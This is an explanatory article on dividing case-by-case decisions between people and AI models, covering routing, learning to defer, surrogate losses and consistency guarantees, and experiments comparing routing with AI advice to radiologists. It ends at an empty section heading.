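# Dividing decisions between people and AI: when automated routing beats keeping a human in the loop

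## What it means to divide decisions between people and AI

Many professional decisions are judgements about a single case, such as whether a scan shows disease, an insurance claim is valid or a payment is fraudulent. AI models now make some of these judgements at least as well as trained people. An organisation that has both a model and staff must choose who decides, either once for all cases or separately for each one. Computer scientists, economists, doctors and engineers have studied this problem under names that include triage, delegation, deferral and function allocation.

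When a doctor wants to know whether a chest X-ray shows pneumonia, an AI model can use the image to estimate the probability of each of several diseases. A radiologist looks at the same image but usually also knows something about the patient. In *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2026) tested a model called CheXpert with 227 professional radiologists. CheXpert was trained on 224,316 chest X-rays and uses only images. The paper gives the example of a cloudy patch that could be fluid, pus or blood. If the patient has had a persistent cough, pus from pneumonia is the likely explanation; without a cough, cancer becomes more likely.

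### Three arrangements and two baselines

The hospital could let the AI read every film, or let radiologists read every film without it. Any joint arrangement has to improve on these two baselines, AI alone and person alone.

Under *routing*, a router assigns each film to either the AI or a radiologist. The router may be a fixed rule, such as having the AI report every film on which it is at least 98% confident, or a second model trained for the job. The films sent to radiologists are the *referred cases*. Storey, Chung and colleagues (2026), in *AI Triage of Normal Chest Radiographs*, tested the sorting step at five hospital sites of Britain's National Health Service in a silent trial, in which the model ran in the background without affecting care. Of 63,083 X-rays, the model classed 12,422, about 20%, as normal, and expert reviewers found 31 clinically significant misses among them. The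 reported miss rate of 0.05% is a share of all the X-rays. As a share of the films that a router would have left to the AI, it is 0.25%. The reviewers looked only at films on which the model and the radiologist's report disagreed, so neither figure counts lesions that both missed.

An arrangement with a *human in the loop* has a person make or approve the decision in every case, usually with AI advice in view. For example, a radiologist looks at an X-ray, sees beside it the model's estimate of an 85% chance of pneumonia, and writes the report. This is the normal arrangement in American medicine, where the AI tools that the regulator has approved for clinical decisions typically play a supporting role, as Agarwal and colleagues note. Pranav Rajpurkar, who worked on the radiologist experiment, and the physician Eric Topol are among the prominent people in the field who want to move away from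 it. They called in an editorial for a clear separation of roles between AI and radiologists, according to the Radiological Society of North America (RSNA, 2025).

A *combination rule* merges two judgements made separately. The radiologist and the AI each read the film without seeing the other's answer, and a fixed rule combines their answers, for example by averaging the two probabilities. In *Beyond AI advice*, Berger, Analytis and colleagues (2026) study another such rule, the hybrid confirmation tree, in which the answer stands if the person and the AI agree, and a second person breaks the tie if they disagree.

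Real systems can mix these. Agarwal and colleagues analyse a router that sends each case to the AI, to a radiologist who sees the AI's prediction, or to a radiologist who does not. Terminology also varies. *AI, Meet Human*, a survey by Punzi, Pellungrini and colleagues (2024), calls the router an "orchestrator", covers routing under "learning to abstain", and calls a person who accepts or rejects the AI's answer a "human overseer".

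### Confidence, thresholds and misplaced weight

*Confidence* is the probability that a judge, human or AI, assigns to its own answer being right. A model that puts the probability of pneumonia at 8%, and so answers "no pneumonia", is 92% confident. People can also state their confidence. In the experiment by Agarwal and colleagues, radiologists moved a slider whose labelled intervals ran from "highly unlikely" to "highly likely".

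*Calibration* is agreement between stated confidence and actual frequency. If a radiologist gives 200 answers at 70% confidence and 140 are right, she is calibrated at that level; if only 110 are right, she is overconfident. A model can be perfectly calibrated and still be useless to a router. For example, a model that ignored the image and gave every patient the hospital's average rate of pneumonia would be perfectly calibrated, but its confidence would be the same on every film.

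A *threshold* is a cut-off, and a routing system needs one for decisions and one for assignments. The decision threshold is the probability of disease above which the patient gets a follow-up, and it depends on how harmful each kind of error is. In the model Agarwal and colleagues use, the radiologist recommends follow-up when the odds of disease exceed the harm of a false alarm divided by the harm of a missed case. If a miss is nine times as bad as a false alarm, the cut-off is odds of 1 to 9, or a probability of 10%. A film at 12% is then a much closer call than one at 50%, so a router that referred the films nearest 50% would pick the wrong ones.

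The routing threshold is the confidence below which a film goes to a person. A high threshold makes patients safer from AI errors but leaves few films for the AI to handle alone. *Autonomous Chest Radiograph Reporting Using AI*, a study of 1,529 Danish patients, found that the AI flagged 99.1% of abnormal films, against 72.3% for the radiologists' reports. At that cautious setting, the AI could have cleared 28% of the normal films without a radiologist, or 7.8% of all films.

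When a person decides with AI advice, the outcome depends on how much weight the advice gets. *Automation bias* means giving an AI's output more weight than it deserves, and *automation neglect* means giving it less. Agarwal and colleagues turn this into a formula:

log odds after advice = b × (log of the factor by which the AI's evidence should shift the odds) + d × (log odds from the radiologist's own reading)

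An ideal reasoner has b = d = 1. A radiologist with b greater than d shows automation bias, and one with b smaller than d shows automation neglect. Suppose a radiologist's own reading gives odds of 1 to 4 for pneumonia, or 20%, and the AI's prediction, properly weighed, should multiply those odds by 6. She should then arrive at odds of 6 to 4, or 60%. If d is 1, she arrives at 38% when b is 0.5 and 79% when b is 1.5. With a decision threshold of 50%, the radiologist with b = 0.5 calls the film clear although the combined evidence favours pneumonia.

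*Complementarity* means that the joint system performs better than either the person or the AI alone. If radiologists get 80% of films right, the AI 85% and the two together 83%, the AI has helped the radiologists, but the hospital would get more correct answers by using the AI alone. *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (2026) uses "augmentation" for beating the unaided person and "synergy" for beating both. A meta-analysis of 106 experiments by Vaccaro and colleagues (2024) found substantial augmentation but little synergy. On average, the combinations did better than people alone but worse than whichever of the person or the AI was better alone. *When Can Human-AI Teams Outperform Individuals?* (2026) cites this shortfall as 0.23 on a standardised scale, with complementarity in only 30% of cases.

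Some writers would not apply the term "complementarity" to routing. *Epistemology gives a Future to Complementarity in Human-AI Interactions* (2026) requires the person and the AI to exchange information, so that their joint answer may differ from both of their original answers. A pure router never produces such an answer, but it can still pass the performance test, which is the sense of complementarity that matters for choosing between arrangements.

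### How much routing gains

Whether routing beats AI alone turns on a short piece of arithmetic. Let r be the share of cases that the router refers, a the AI's accuracy on those cases, h the accuracy of people on them, and k the AI's accuracy on everything else. Then:

accuracy of AI alone = (1 − r) × k + r × a

accuracy of routing = (1 − r) × k + r × h

The AI decides the unreferred cases either way, so that term cancels when one line is subtracted from the other:

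**gain over AI alone = r × (h − a)**

The gain is the share of cases referred, multiplied by the difference between human and AI accuracy on those cases. In an invented example, a hospital has 1,000 films and the router refers 150 of them to radiologists. The AI would be right on 60% of those 150 films, and the radiologists are right on 70%. The gain is 0.15 × 10, or 1.5 percentage points, which is 15 more correct decisions.

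| Arrangement | Correct on the 150 referred | Correct on the other 850 | Correct in all | Human readings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI alone | 90 | 782 | 872 | 0 |
| Person alone | 105 | 731 | 836 | 1,000 |
| Routing | 105 | 782 | 887 | 150 |

The radiologists in this example are less accurate than the AI overall, but routing some cases to them still helps. The formula compares people and the AI on the particular cases the router sends to people, rather than on their overall averages. If the radiologists were right on only 55% of those 150 cases, routing would lose 0.75 points compared with the AI alone. The comparison with people alone uses the remaining 850 cases, where the AI is right on 92% and the radiologists on 86%, so routing gains 0.85 × 6 = 5.1 points. Routing achieves complementarity when it is more accurate than both the AI alone and people alone.

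The 15 is also a net figure. The radiologists might correct 40 of the AI's 60 errors on the referred films but misread 25 films that the AI had read correctly.

The formula is a version of one in *The Algorithmic Automation Problem* (Raghu, Blumer and colleagues, 2019), which subtracts the algorithm's error from the human error on each case that goes to people and adds up the differences. The paper applies it to photographs of the retina that doctors use to diagnose diabetic eye disease. Doctors had an error rate of about 5.5%, the algorithm about 4% when it handled every image, and a division of the images between them about 3.5%. The algorithm made no errors on roughly 40% of the images, and its mistakes were concentrated enough for a router to find many of them.

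Part of that last half point arises because several doctors could look at each referred image when there were fewer to read. Staff who can read 1,000 images once can read 150 images more than six times each, so h depends on how the hospital uses the time that routing frees. It may also depend on routing itself, since people who see only the referred cases may judge differently from people who see every case. A figure for h taken from ordinary practice is therefore only a first estimate.

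### Other tests that routing has to pass

AI alone is often the easiest baseline to compute, but a router that beats it may still be the wrong choice. Suppose radiologists with AI advice get 895 of the same 1,000 films right. Routing gets 15 more films right than AI alone, but fewer than radiologists with advice.

A combination rule could also beat routing. Suppose the AI and the radiologist are both right on 758 films, both wrong on 50, and disagree on 192, which fits the totals in the table. The confirmation tree gets the 758 right and the 50 wrong, and a second radiologist decides the other 192. She has to get 130 of those right, or 68%, for the tree to overtake routing. Routing also gets the 50 shared errors wrong, whether it sends them to the AI or the radiologist. The result therefore depends on the overlap between human and AI errors as well as the accuracy of each. *Robust Human-AI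 Complementarity under Uncertainty* (2026) derives conditions on that overlap for collaboration to beat both judges, and finds that current models do not naturally meet them across a range of forecasting benchmarks.

Human time is also a cost. In the example, routing uses 150 readings to gain 15 correct decisions, or ten readings for each. Agarwal and colleagues paid piece rates of $7.50 to $13.00, so each extra correct decision would cost $75 to $130. Moving from routing to advice gains another 8 correct decisions but takes another 850 readings, or roughly $800 to $1,400 per decision. That could be worth paying to catch a missed cancer but far too much for a trivial finding. Advice does not seem to recover much of this cost by making people faster. Agarwal and colleagues found that radiologists took about as long with the AI as without it, and EMJ's *AI Speeds Chest X-Ray Reading but Not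 Accuracy* describes a test of four commercial tools that saved some radiologists 6 to 17 seconds per film, with no improvement in accuracy.

Counting correct decisions also treats all errors as equal. Those 15 extra correct decisions might consist of 20 fewer false alarms and 5 more missed cases. If a miss is nine times as bad as a false alarm, routing has added 45 units of harm and prevented only 20. Agarwal and colleagues choose, for each case, the option with the lowest sum of expected harm from errors and cost of human time. Raghu and colleagues add a weight for planners who regard an AI's error as worse than the same error by a person. They point out that even a heavy weight need not end automation, because it makes no difference on images where the algorithm makes no errors.

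### From whole functions to single cases

The question is older than modern AI. Psychologists led by Paul Fitts of Ohio State University wrote *Human Engineering for an Effective Air-Navigation and Traffic-Control System* (Fitts, Henneman and colleagues, 1951), a report on air traffic control for the American authorities. They listed what people and machines of the day each did better. People were better at detecting faint sights and sounds, perceiving patterns, improvising, recalling relevant facts after a long time, reasoning inductively and exercising judgement. Machines were faster and stronger, and better at routine work, storing information briefly, computing and doing many things at once. The psychologists cautioned that nobody could foresee what machines might later do, and warned that people are poor monitors of automatic equipment and may lose skills they seldom use.

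Engineers took the list as a way to assign whole functions to either the machine or the operator. De Winter and Dodou (2011), in *Why the Fitts list has persisted throughout the history of function allocation*, defend it as a good approximation, but they also record the complaint that it is static, and that Fitts himself in 1962 called the effort "trivial and somewhat misleading". Often a person and a computer can both do a task acceptably, and which of them should do it depends on the moment. Rouse, Chu and colleagues (1976), in *Pilot Interaction with Automated Airborne Decision Making Systems*, a progress report for NASA, treated pilot and computer as two imperfect servers facing one queue of tasks, and asked when the computer should step in as the state of the aircraft, the pilot and the computer changed. Case-by-case routing also lets the allocation change, but bases it on who is more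 likely to be right about the case at hand. Raghu and colleagues observe that an algorithm can help to make that choice, which earlier automation could not.

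## Sending each case to the better judge: how routing systems are trained

Supporters of routing judge a model by what it adds to the people who work with it. Madras, Pitassi and Zemel, who named learning to defer in *Predict Responsibly* (2017), tell developers to "train and evaluate the performance of the pipeline with this model included". By this standard, a weaker model that is right where doctors go wrong can be more useful than a highly accurate one that fails on the same cases they do. Mozannar, Lang and colleagues write in *Who Should Predict?* (2023) that people who see an AI's answer over-rely on it when it is wrong, and that such teams rarely outperform both the person and the AI. If routing gives each case to only one of the two, the person has no AI answer to rely on.

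A router then has to predict, before anyone reads the film, who is likelier to read it correctly.

### Chow's rule leaves out the person

The oldest routing rule takes only the machine into account. C. K. Chow, who worked on machines that read printed characters, published it in 1970 in a study of the trade-off between errors and rejected characters. Mozannar and Sontag (2020) give a modern version in *Consistent Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert*. If the penalty is 1 for a wrong answer and always w for withholding an answer, the model should answer only when it is at least 1 − w confident. An answer given with confidence a is wrong with probability 1 − a, so answering has the lower expected penalty whenever 1 − a is below w. If the penalty for rejecting a character is a fifth of the penalty for misreading it, the machine should reject every character it is less than 80% confident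 about.

This is selective prediction, and it works well when the rejected characters go to a clerk who can read nearly anything. Doctors' accuracy varies more from case to case. Madras and colleagues describe a model that is bad at detecting non-pigmented melanoma, a skin cancer without the usual dark colour, and so withholds its answer whenever a lesion might be one. If the doctor is even worse at detecting it, the patient would have been better off with the model's uncertain answer. Verma and Nalisnick (2022) make the same point about self-driving cars in *Calibrated Learning to Defer with One-vs-All Classifiers*. A car that uses a confidence threshold hands over the wheel whenever its confidence is low, whereas one that uses learning to defer does so only if the human is likely to drive that stretch better.

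Madras and colleagues also prove that a fixed threshold gives the same result as learning to defer if the person's expected loss is the same on every case. A radiologist who is right 85% of the time on every kind of film would meet this condition, but few people are that consistent across cases.

### The optimal rule

Write a(x) for the AI's highest class probability on case x, h(x) for the probability that the person gets that case right, and c for the cost of asking, measured in errors. If the AI decides, the expected loss is 1 − a(x). If the person decides, it is 1 − h(x) + c. The person is the better choice when her expected loss is lower, which gives the rule:

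**refer when h(x) − c > a(x)**

Mozannar and Sontag prove that, when there is no asking cost, no other rule using the same information makes fewer errors, and they note that a cost like c is easy to add to the analysis. The rule also follows from the gain formula, r × (h − a), which equals the sum of h(x) − a(x) over the referred cases, divided by the number of all cases. After subtracting the cost of asking, referring a case increases the total gain if its difference exceeds c and reduces it if the difference is smaller. If some errors do more harm than others, the rule should compare expected harm instead of error probabilities. If staff can take only a limited number of cases, the router should send them those with the largest differences.

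In an invented example, a hospital's radiologists are right on 85% of films overall, and the hospital sets c at 3 percentage points. A planner who follows Chow would set w at 0.18 for every referral, the 15% chance of error plus the 3 points, which makes the threshold 82%. With that threshold, two films go to the wrong judge.

| | AI's confidence, a(x) | Radiologist's chance of being right, h(x) | h(x) − c | 82% threshold | Optimal rule |
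|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Film A: possible small nodule behind the heart | 70% | 60% | 57% | Refer | AI decides |
| Film B: cloudy patch | 88% | 97% | 94% | AI decides | Refer |

Radiologists often miss nodules like the one on film A, so referring the film to a radiologist is 13 points worse than leaving it to the AI. For film B, the radiologist knows whether the patient has had a cough, but the AI doesn't have that information. Leaving that film to the AI is 6 points worse than referring it, even though the AI's confidence is quite high.

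Film B also shows why h(x) is hard to estimate. The router usually has the same image as the AI and no access to the patient's history. It cannot identify the patients whose history will settle the diagnosis, so it can at best learn that radiologists do well on films that look like this one.

### Why a network cannot learn from a count of errors

A hospital cares about the error rate of the whole system. Each case counts as 1 if the AI or person assigned to it gets it wrong, and 0 otherwise. The error rate is the average over all cases.

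Neural networks learn by gradient descent, in which a program makes many tiny changes to the network's weights, each in the direction that lowers the loss. A count of errors gives the program no direction to follow, because nearly every tiny change leaves every decision, and so the count, as it was. The count jumps only when a change moves a film between the person and the AI or alters the AI's diagnosis. Developers therefore train on a surrogate loss, a smooth formula that should be lowest for the same router as the error count.

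Choosing the surrogate is hard. Madras and colleagues replaced the yes-or-no referral with a probability of referral, which they used to weight the person's loss against the AI's. When Mozannar and Sontag tried their own version of this loss on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs in ten classes, the system learned never to refer an image. The network came to fit its training images almost perfectly. Its loss on them fell towards zero while the person's loss stayed the same, so the AI looked like the better judge of every training image.

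### Treating "refer" as one more answer

Mozannar and Sontag's own surrogate adds "refer" to the list of possible answers. For pneumonia the network then has three outputs: pneumonia, no pneumonia and refer. A function called softmax turns the three scores into positive shares q that add up to 1, and the largest share determines what happens to the film. Each training example consists of the film, the true answer y and the radiologist's own answer m. The loss on one example is:

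L = −log q(y) − [m = y] × log q(refer)

The bracket is 1 if the radiologist was right and 0 if she was wrong. Suppose the network gives pneumonia 50%, no pneumonia 20% and refer 30%, and the patient does have pneumonia. If the radiologist missed it, the loss is −log 0.5, or 0.69, and training raises the share of "pneumonia" and lowers the other two. If she caught it, the loss also includes −log 0.3, for a total of 1.90, and training raises the score of "refer" and lowers that of "no pneumonia". The score of "pneumonia" doesn't change, because its share is already one half, which is the ideal value when the loss includes both terms.

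Averaged over many films like this one, the loss leads to the optimal rule. The class y appears in the first term with its true probability, and "refer" appears in the second with probability h(x). A sum of this kind is lowest when the shares are proportional to those weights. The weights add up to 1 + h(x), so at the minimum:

q(y) = P(y) / (1 + h(x)) and q(refer) = h(x) / (1 + h(x))

The shares all have the same denominator, so "refer" has the largest share exactly when h(x) is greater than the highest class probability. If pneumonia has a probability of 60% and the radiologist is right on 80% of such films, the shares are 33% for pneumonia, 22% for no pneumonia and 44% for refer, so the film goes to the radiologist.

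A surrogate loss is consistent, or Bayes-consistent, if minimising it also minimises the true error rate. This guarantee assumes that the minimisation runs over all possible functions and uses the true probabilities rather than a sample, whereas a real network covers only some functions and learns from limited data. Mozannar and Sontag were the first to find a consistent loss for problems with more than two classes, and most later losses are variations on theirs or attempts to repair it.

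### Human accuracy above 100%

The formula for q(refer) can be turned round to recover the network's estimate of human accuracy:

h(x) = q(refer) / (1 − q(refer))

The person's implied accuracy is q(refer) / (1 − q(refer)). Accuracy can't exceed 100%, so q(refer) should never exceed one half. But softmax allows any share up to 1, and if a trained network gives "refer" 60%, the implied accuracy is 0.6 / 0.4, or 150%.

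Verma and Nalisnick show how easy the mistake is to make. If the AI cannot tell two classes apart and a person is always right, the ideal shares are 1/4 for each class and 1/2 for "refer", although one would expect "refer" to get nearly everything. They then trained a network on CIFAR-10 with a simulated expert who was right 75% of the time on five classes and 20% of the time on the other five. On 39.4% of the test images, the network's outputs implied a human accuracy above 1. After they rounded those values down to 1, the estimates were still off by an average of 7.58 percentage points.

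The referral can still be correct, because it depends only on which share is largest, so this doesn't undermine the consistency proof. But it is a problem if the hospital needs the number itself, for example to change the penalty for asking once the system is trained, or to rank the films when its radiologists have time for only some of them.

Verma and Nalisnick's repair replaces the single contest with a set of separate yes-or-no questions, one for each class and one for whether the person will be right. This is the one-versus-all form. Each question has its own score g, and with φ(t) = log(1 + e^−t) the loss is:

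L = φ(g for the true class) + sum of φ(−g) over the other classes + φ(g for refer) if the person was right, or φ(−g for refer) if she was wrong

The estimate of human accuracy is now 1 / (1 + e^−g), which always lies between 0 and 1. The loss is also consistent. In the same CIFAR-10 test, the average calibration error fell to 3.01 points, and on skin lesions, galaxy photographs and hate speech, accuracy matched or exceeded that of the softmax form. The drawback is that the AI's class probabilities no longer have to add up to 1.

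### Training the model with the router, or adding a router later

The methods described so far train the AI and the router together. The older approach, which Raghu and colleagues used for retinal photographs, first trains the AI to be as accurate as possible, then trains a second model to predict when the person errs, and compares the AI's estimated chance of error with the person's. With perfect estimates, this also produces the optimal rule. *Sample Efficient Learning of Predictors that Complement Humans* (Charusaie, Mozannar and colleagues, 2022) reports that developers of deployed systems typically train the AI without considering the person.

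Joint training can do better because it lets the AI sacrifice accuracy on cases that the person handles well. Mozannar and Sontag illustrate this with two groups of patients and a model that can draw only one straight line between sick and healthy. Each group needs a different line, and the human expert is perfect on the larger group. A model trained alone ends up with a compromise that suits neither group, while a jointly trained model can fit the smaller group and send the larger one to the expert.

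In 200 simulations of a similar set-up, their method beat staged training by 6.4 points on average with an altered loss, but did no better than staged training with their standard loss. The standard loss includes −log q(y) on every film, so it penalizes the network for giving the right diagnosis a low probability even on films that it refers. The altered loss drops this term wherever the expert is right, but has no consistency guarantee.

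Charusaie and colleagues derived bounds on how much accuracy staged training can lose compared with joint training. The bounds use the VC dimension, which measures the flexibility of a family of models as the largest number of points it can label in every possible way. For straight lines in a plane, it is three. In the worst case, staged training lowers accuracy by at least 1 / (VC dimension + 1), which is 25 percentage points for straight lines but only 0.1 for a family with a VC dimension of 999. For a well-chosen pair of families, the loss is at most the router's VC dimension divided by the AI's. In their experiment on CIFAR-10, the advantage of joint training also shrank as the network grew.

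Staged training can overtake joint training when few cases have human answers. A hospital might have 100,000 films with a confirmed diagnosis but only 2,000 that a particular radiologist has read. Staged training can train the AI on all 100,000 and the router on the 2,000, while joint training in its plain form can use only the 2,000. Charusaie and colleagues found that staged training did better when few images had human answers, even against a joint method that first trained on the images without them.

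When human answers are scarce, a model can fill in the missing ones. Mozannar and Sontag used CIFAR-10H, in which online workers labelled 10,000 of the photographs. They trained a model on half of those to predict when the workers err, and used its predictions to simulate human answers for 50,000 other images. Joint training then reached 96.3% accuracy, while staged training reached 95.1%, no better than the 95.2% an average worker achieved alone.

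I would not read much into either result on its own, since both come from small photographs.

An organisation that buys a finished model can only add a router, because it cannot retrain the model. The bounds suggest that it need not lose much by this if the model is a large modern network. Specialisation also has a drawback that the accuracy figures do not show. Mozannar and colleagues warn that a jointly trained model may make many errors on the cases it refers, and they propose an extra training term that makes it learn those cases too. Without that term, the model may be a poor substitute when a hospital's radiologist is ill, leaves or becomes less accurate. Montreuil (2026), in *Towards Robust Human–AI Decision-Making via Learning-to-Defer*, lists adapting to changing experts as work still under way.

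### Even straight lines are hard

The consistency guarantee covers all possible functions. Mozannar and colleagues studied a very small set of them, in which the AI separates the two classes with a straight line (or a flat surface, when there are more than two measurements) and the router separates "refer" from "keep" in the same way. They also assumed that some pair of lines makes no errors.

Without a router, a standard method called linear programming quickly finds a perfect line if one exists. Mozannar and colleagues prove that with a router, no fast algorithm is guaranteed to find a pair that does noticeably better than a coin toss, even when a perfect pair exists. The proof assumes that NP differs from RP, which nearly all computer scientists believe. In the proof, the person answers "no" to everything, so the system answers "yes" only when the router sends the case to the AI and the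 AI says "yes." Those cases form the overlap of two half-planes. Earlier work had shown that learning such an overlap is hard, so learning to route must be hard as well.

A hard problem can still be solvable at moderate size. The same paper turns the linear case into a mixed-integer linear program, a type of problem in which some unknowns must be whole numbers and for which good commercial software exists. Each training case i gets two unknowns that are either 0 or 1: rᵢ, for whether the router refers it, and tᵢ, for whether the AI gets it wrong. A third unknown, φᵢ, must be at least 0 and at least tᵢ − rᵢ, so it counts an AI error only if the AI keeps the case. The software then minimises:

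sum over all cases of φᵢ + rᵢ × [person wrong on case i]

Further constraints tie rᵢ and tᵢ to the two lines. With 1,000 cases, there are 2,000 of these 0-or-1 unknowns and 4,000 constraints. The method minimises the number of errors itself, not a surrogate. It can also take extra conditions, such as a cap on referrals or equal error rates across groups, which Mozannar and colleagues write out. But it takes too long on large datasets, and it does not train deep networks.

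For those, they propose another surrogate:

L = −2 × log( q(y) + [m = y] × q(refer) )

The new loss adds the two shares before taking the logarithm. If the radiologist is right, the network can lower the loss by giving the right diagnosis, by referring, or by any mix of the two. On the earlier film, with 50% on "pneumonia" and 30% on "refer", the loss is −2 × log 0.8, or 0.45. As "refer" rises to nearly 100%, Mozannar and Sontag's loss grows without limit because the share on "pneumonia" vanishes. The new loss falls to nearly zero, so the AI can specialise.

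In a simulation with 1,000 training cases, the exact method had an error rate of 11.2%, the new surrogate 17.8% and the best older method 21.4%. The lowest possible error rate was 7.5%, which the exact method did not reach because a perfect fit to the training cases is not a perfect fit to new ones.

### The guarantees since 2023

The new surrogate has a property called realizable H-consistency, where H is the family of models the developer is using. Minimising the surrogate within H finds a model that makes no errors together with the person, but only if H contains one. Bayes-consistency applies to every kind of data but requires an unlimited family of models. Neither property implies the other, and Mozannar and colleagues could not tell whether their loss had both.

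Mao, Mohri and Zhong (2024), in *Realizable H-Consistent and Bayes-Consistent Loss Functions for Learning to Defer*, proved that it does. They also found a related loss that keeps both properties when asking has a cost, which any real router needs. They then bounded the error when training stops short of the minimum. For an unlimited family, if the surrogate (without its factor of 2) is within t of its lowest value, the system's error rate is within √(2t) of the best possible. To guarantee an error rate within one percentage point of the best, t must be at most 0.00005. That target is hard to reach, so the bound is more useful for showing that training moves toward the best possible error rate than for judging a particular router.

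Losses with better guarantees have hardly improved accuracy. Mao, Mohri and Zhong compared six versions of these losses on three real datasets. The gap in accuracy between the best and the worst was 0.6 points on hate speech, 0.8 on predictions of reoffending and 0.6 on CIFAR-10H, often no more than the variation between runs. The number of referrals varied much more. On CIFAR-10H, the system trained with Mozannar and Sontag's loss referred 36% of the images, while the one trained with the most accurate of the new losses referred 23%. If the same were true in a hospital, the choice of loss would affect radiologists' workload more than patients' outcomes.

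Most organisations can refer a case to more than one person, which complicates the theory. Mao, Mohri and Zhong (2025) extended realizable H-consistency to several experts, both for joint training and for a router added to a finished model. With two or more experts, their theorem does not cover the logarithmic loss that works for one, but a version without the logarithm has all the guarantees. For each example, this version's loss is 1 minus the total share that the network gives to the true class and to every expert who was right.

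In *Beyond Augmented-Action Surrogates for Multi-Expert Learning-to-Defer*, Montreuil, Carlier and colleagues (2026) tested such losses by training networks on CIFAR-10 with pools of 8, 16 or 32 simulated experts whose skills largely duplicated each other. The table gives the percentage of images the whole system got right.

| Training loss | 8 experts | 16 experts | 32 experts |
|---|---|---|---|
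| Decoupled (new) | 91.8 | 91.9 | 91.9 |
| AI alone, no referrals | 91.0 | 91.1 | 90.8 |
| Winner-take-all | 85.8 | 86.0 | 85.9 |
| Asymmetric softmax | 86.0 | 82.7 | 78.3 |
| Mao and colleagues (2025) | 70.3 | 70.3 | 70.3 |

Routers trained with three published losses did worse than having no router, regardless of how many experts were in the pool. The several-expert forms of Mozannar and Sontag's loss and of the one-versus-all loss got worse as the pool grew, and neither beat the AI alone at every pool size. All of these losses are consistent, so training with any of them would have produced the best router given unlimited data and model capacity.

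Montreuil and colleagues trace the failures to how the losses work during training. Mozannar and Sontag's loss adds a term for every expert who was right, so a film that six of eight experts read correctly has seven times its normal influence on the network. Films that most experts get right tend to be the easy ones. The winner-take-all loss avoids this by crediting only one expert per case, but it lowers the scores of the others who were right. In a test with a rare specialist, the system trained with this loss never chose the specialist on cases where other experts were also right. The 2025 loss from Mao and colleagues treats a good expert and a mediocre one the same if both were right on the example, and it gives only a weak signal when the network starts far from a good answer. The AI in that system got about 10% of images right, chance level for ten classes, so nearly all of the system's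 70.3% accuracy must have come from the experts.

The decoupled loss separates the two estimates completely. One softmax covers the classes alone, and each expert gets a separate yes-or-no output u for whether he or she will be right. With one expert the loss is:

L = −log p(y) − λ × (log u if the expert was right, or log(1 − u) if wrong)

Here p(y) is the AI's probability for the true class, and λ sets the weight of the expert's part. The router refers a case to the expert when u exceeds the AI's highest class probability. This is close to the staged method of 2019, except that both parts can share one network. It also loses the original appeal of joint training, because the expert's answers no longer affect how the AI's class scores are trained. Simply comparing two good probability estimates did better here than the more elaborate losses published since 2020, though it beat the AI alone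 by only about one point.

How much this matters depends on the number of people involved. The failures affect routers that choose among many staff members. With only one radiologist, a film can have at most twice its normal influence, and there is no colleague whose score could be pushed down.

### Who plays the expert

Most of the evidence in this field comes from recorded or simulated human answers. Madras and colleagues used partly synthetic data because real decisions were hard to obtain, and later researchers have often done the same.

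| Benchmark | Who plays the person |
|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, photographs | A program that does well on some classes and guesses on the rest |
| HAM10000, skin lesions | A neural network that also receives details about the patient |
| Covertype, forest types | Five other trained models |
| HateSpeech, tweets | A program, a model or a real annotator, depending on the paper |
| CIFAR-10H and ImageNet-16H, photographs | Real people |
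| COMPASS, reoffending | Real people |
| NIH chest X-rays | A real annotator, drawn at random from the group whose consensus counts as the truth |

A simulated expert makes routing easier. If it is perfect on cats and guesses on lorries, the router only has to recognise cats. A radiologist's weak spots are unlikely to follow the dataset's labels so neatly, and some depend on information the router lacks. The skin-lesion expert is more realistic in that respect, but it was right only 74% of the time and its errors are those of a neural network.

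Tests with real people have been surprisingly encouraging. Mozannar and colleagues ran seven methods on data about photographs, tweets, reoffending and chest X-rays, and the combined system often beat both the person and the AI. The chest X-ray result makes referral look better than it is, because an annotator who helped form the consensus will agree with it more often than an outsider would, which inflates h. In all of these datasets, people had answered every case, or a random share of them, before any router existed, so the tests measure how well a router can choose between the AI's answers and those earlier human ones.

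## Experiments that compare routing with AI advice

Two experiments by overlapping teams of economists are the strongest evidence that routing can beat giving people AI advice. Answers that people gave without seeing AI advice cannot show whether it does. Both experiments compared leaving each case to the AI alone, to a person who sees the AI's answer, or to a person who does not. Agarwal and colleagues ran one with 227 radiologists. In *Designing Human-AI Collaboration*, Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky (2025) asked members of the public to check facts. Both teams updated their results in August 2026.

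### Advice that changed radiologists' estimates but not their accuracy

The radiologists read chest X-rays of 324 past patients from Stanford's hospitals. Depending on the experimental condition, they saw the X-ray alone or with the AI's predictions, the patient's clinical history, or both. The history consisted of the treating doctor's notes, vital signs and laboratory results. Testing all four combinations allowed the researchers to measure the effects of the predictions and the history separately.

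Radiologists differ a lot in skill, so comparing a group with AI to a group without it would have taken a very large sample. Agarwal and colleagues mostly compared radiologists with themselves. In the largest group, 159 radiologists each read 60 patients' films once, 15 patients in each condition. Another 33 read the same 60 patients' films in all four conditions, in sessions at least two weeks apart to help them forget their earlier answers. The other 35 read 50 patients' films without the AI and then again with it. All the radiologists first studied 50 example films with the AI's output and answered questions to check that they understood it.

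Most chest findings have no definitive test, and doctors order follow-up tests mainly when they already suspect a problem. The researchers therefore asked five chest specialists at Mount Sinai Hospital to estimate the probability of each finding, and counted the finding as present if the average was above 50%. Their main results cover two broad findings: cloudy areas in the lung, and abnormalities of the heart and the space around it.

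By this standard, the AI was better than 78% of the radiologists at ranking patients by risk. Given one patient with a finding and one without, it assigned the higher probability to the patient with the finding 85% of the time. The best statistical combination of the AI's estimate and a radiologist's would have raised this to 88%.

AI advice did not produce that gain. The radiologists paid attention to the AI, and the average gap between their estimates and its predictions shrank by 18%, but their average error did not fall significantly. Access to clinical history reduced their error by 4%, which confirms that radiologists can use information the AI is not given.

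Gains and losses from the advice cancelled out in the average. Advice improved decisions when the AI was confident that a finding was absent, and worsened them when its prediction was uncertain. It also helped radiologists who were unsure, and harmed those who had confidently ruled the finding out. Extra information cannot make an ideal reasoner's decisions worse on average, so the radiologists must have been combining the evidence incorrectly.

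Martin (2026), in *Revisiting the ABCs of Working with AI*, scored the same 227 radiologists on 15 findings, many of them rare. Their accuracy was 90.1% without the AI and 90.6% with it. Less accurate radiologists gained more, as did those whose confidence was closer to their accuracy. But a one-standard-deviation difference in either trait was associated with only 0.5 to 0.7 percentage points of extra gain, so a hospital that gave AI advice only to the radiologists most likely to benefit would probably not gain much.

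### Counting the same evidence twice

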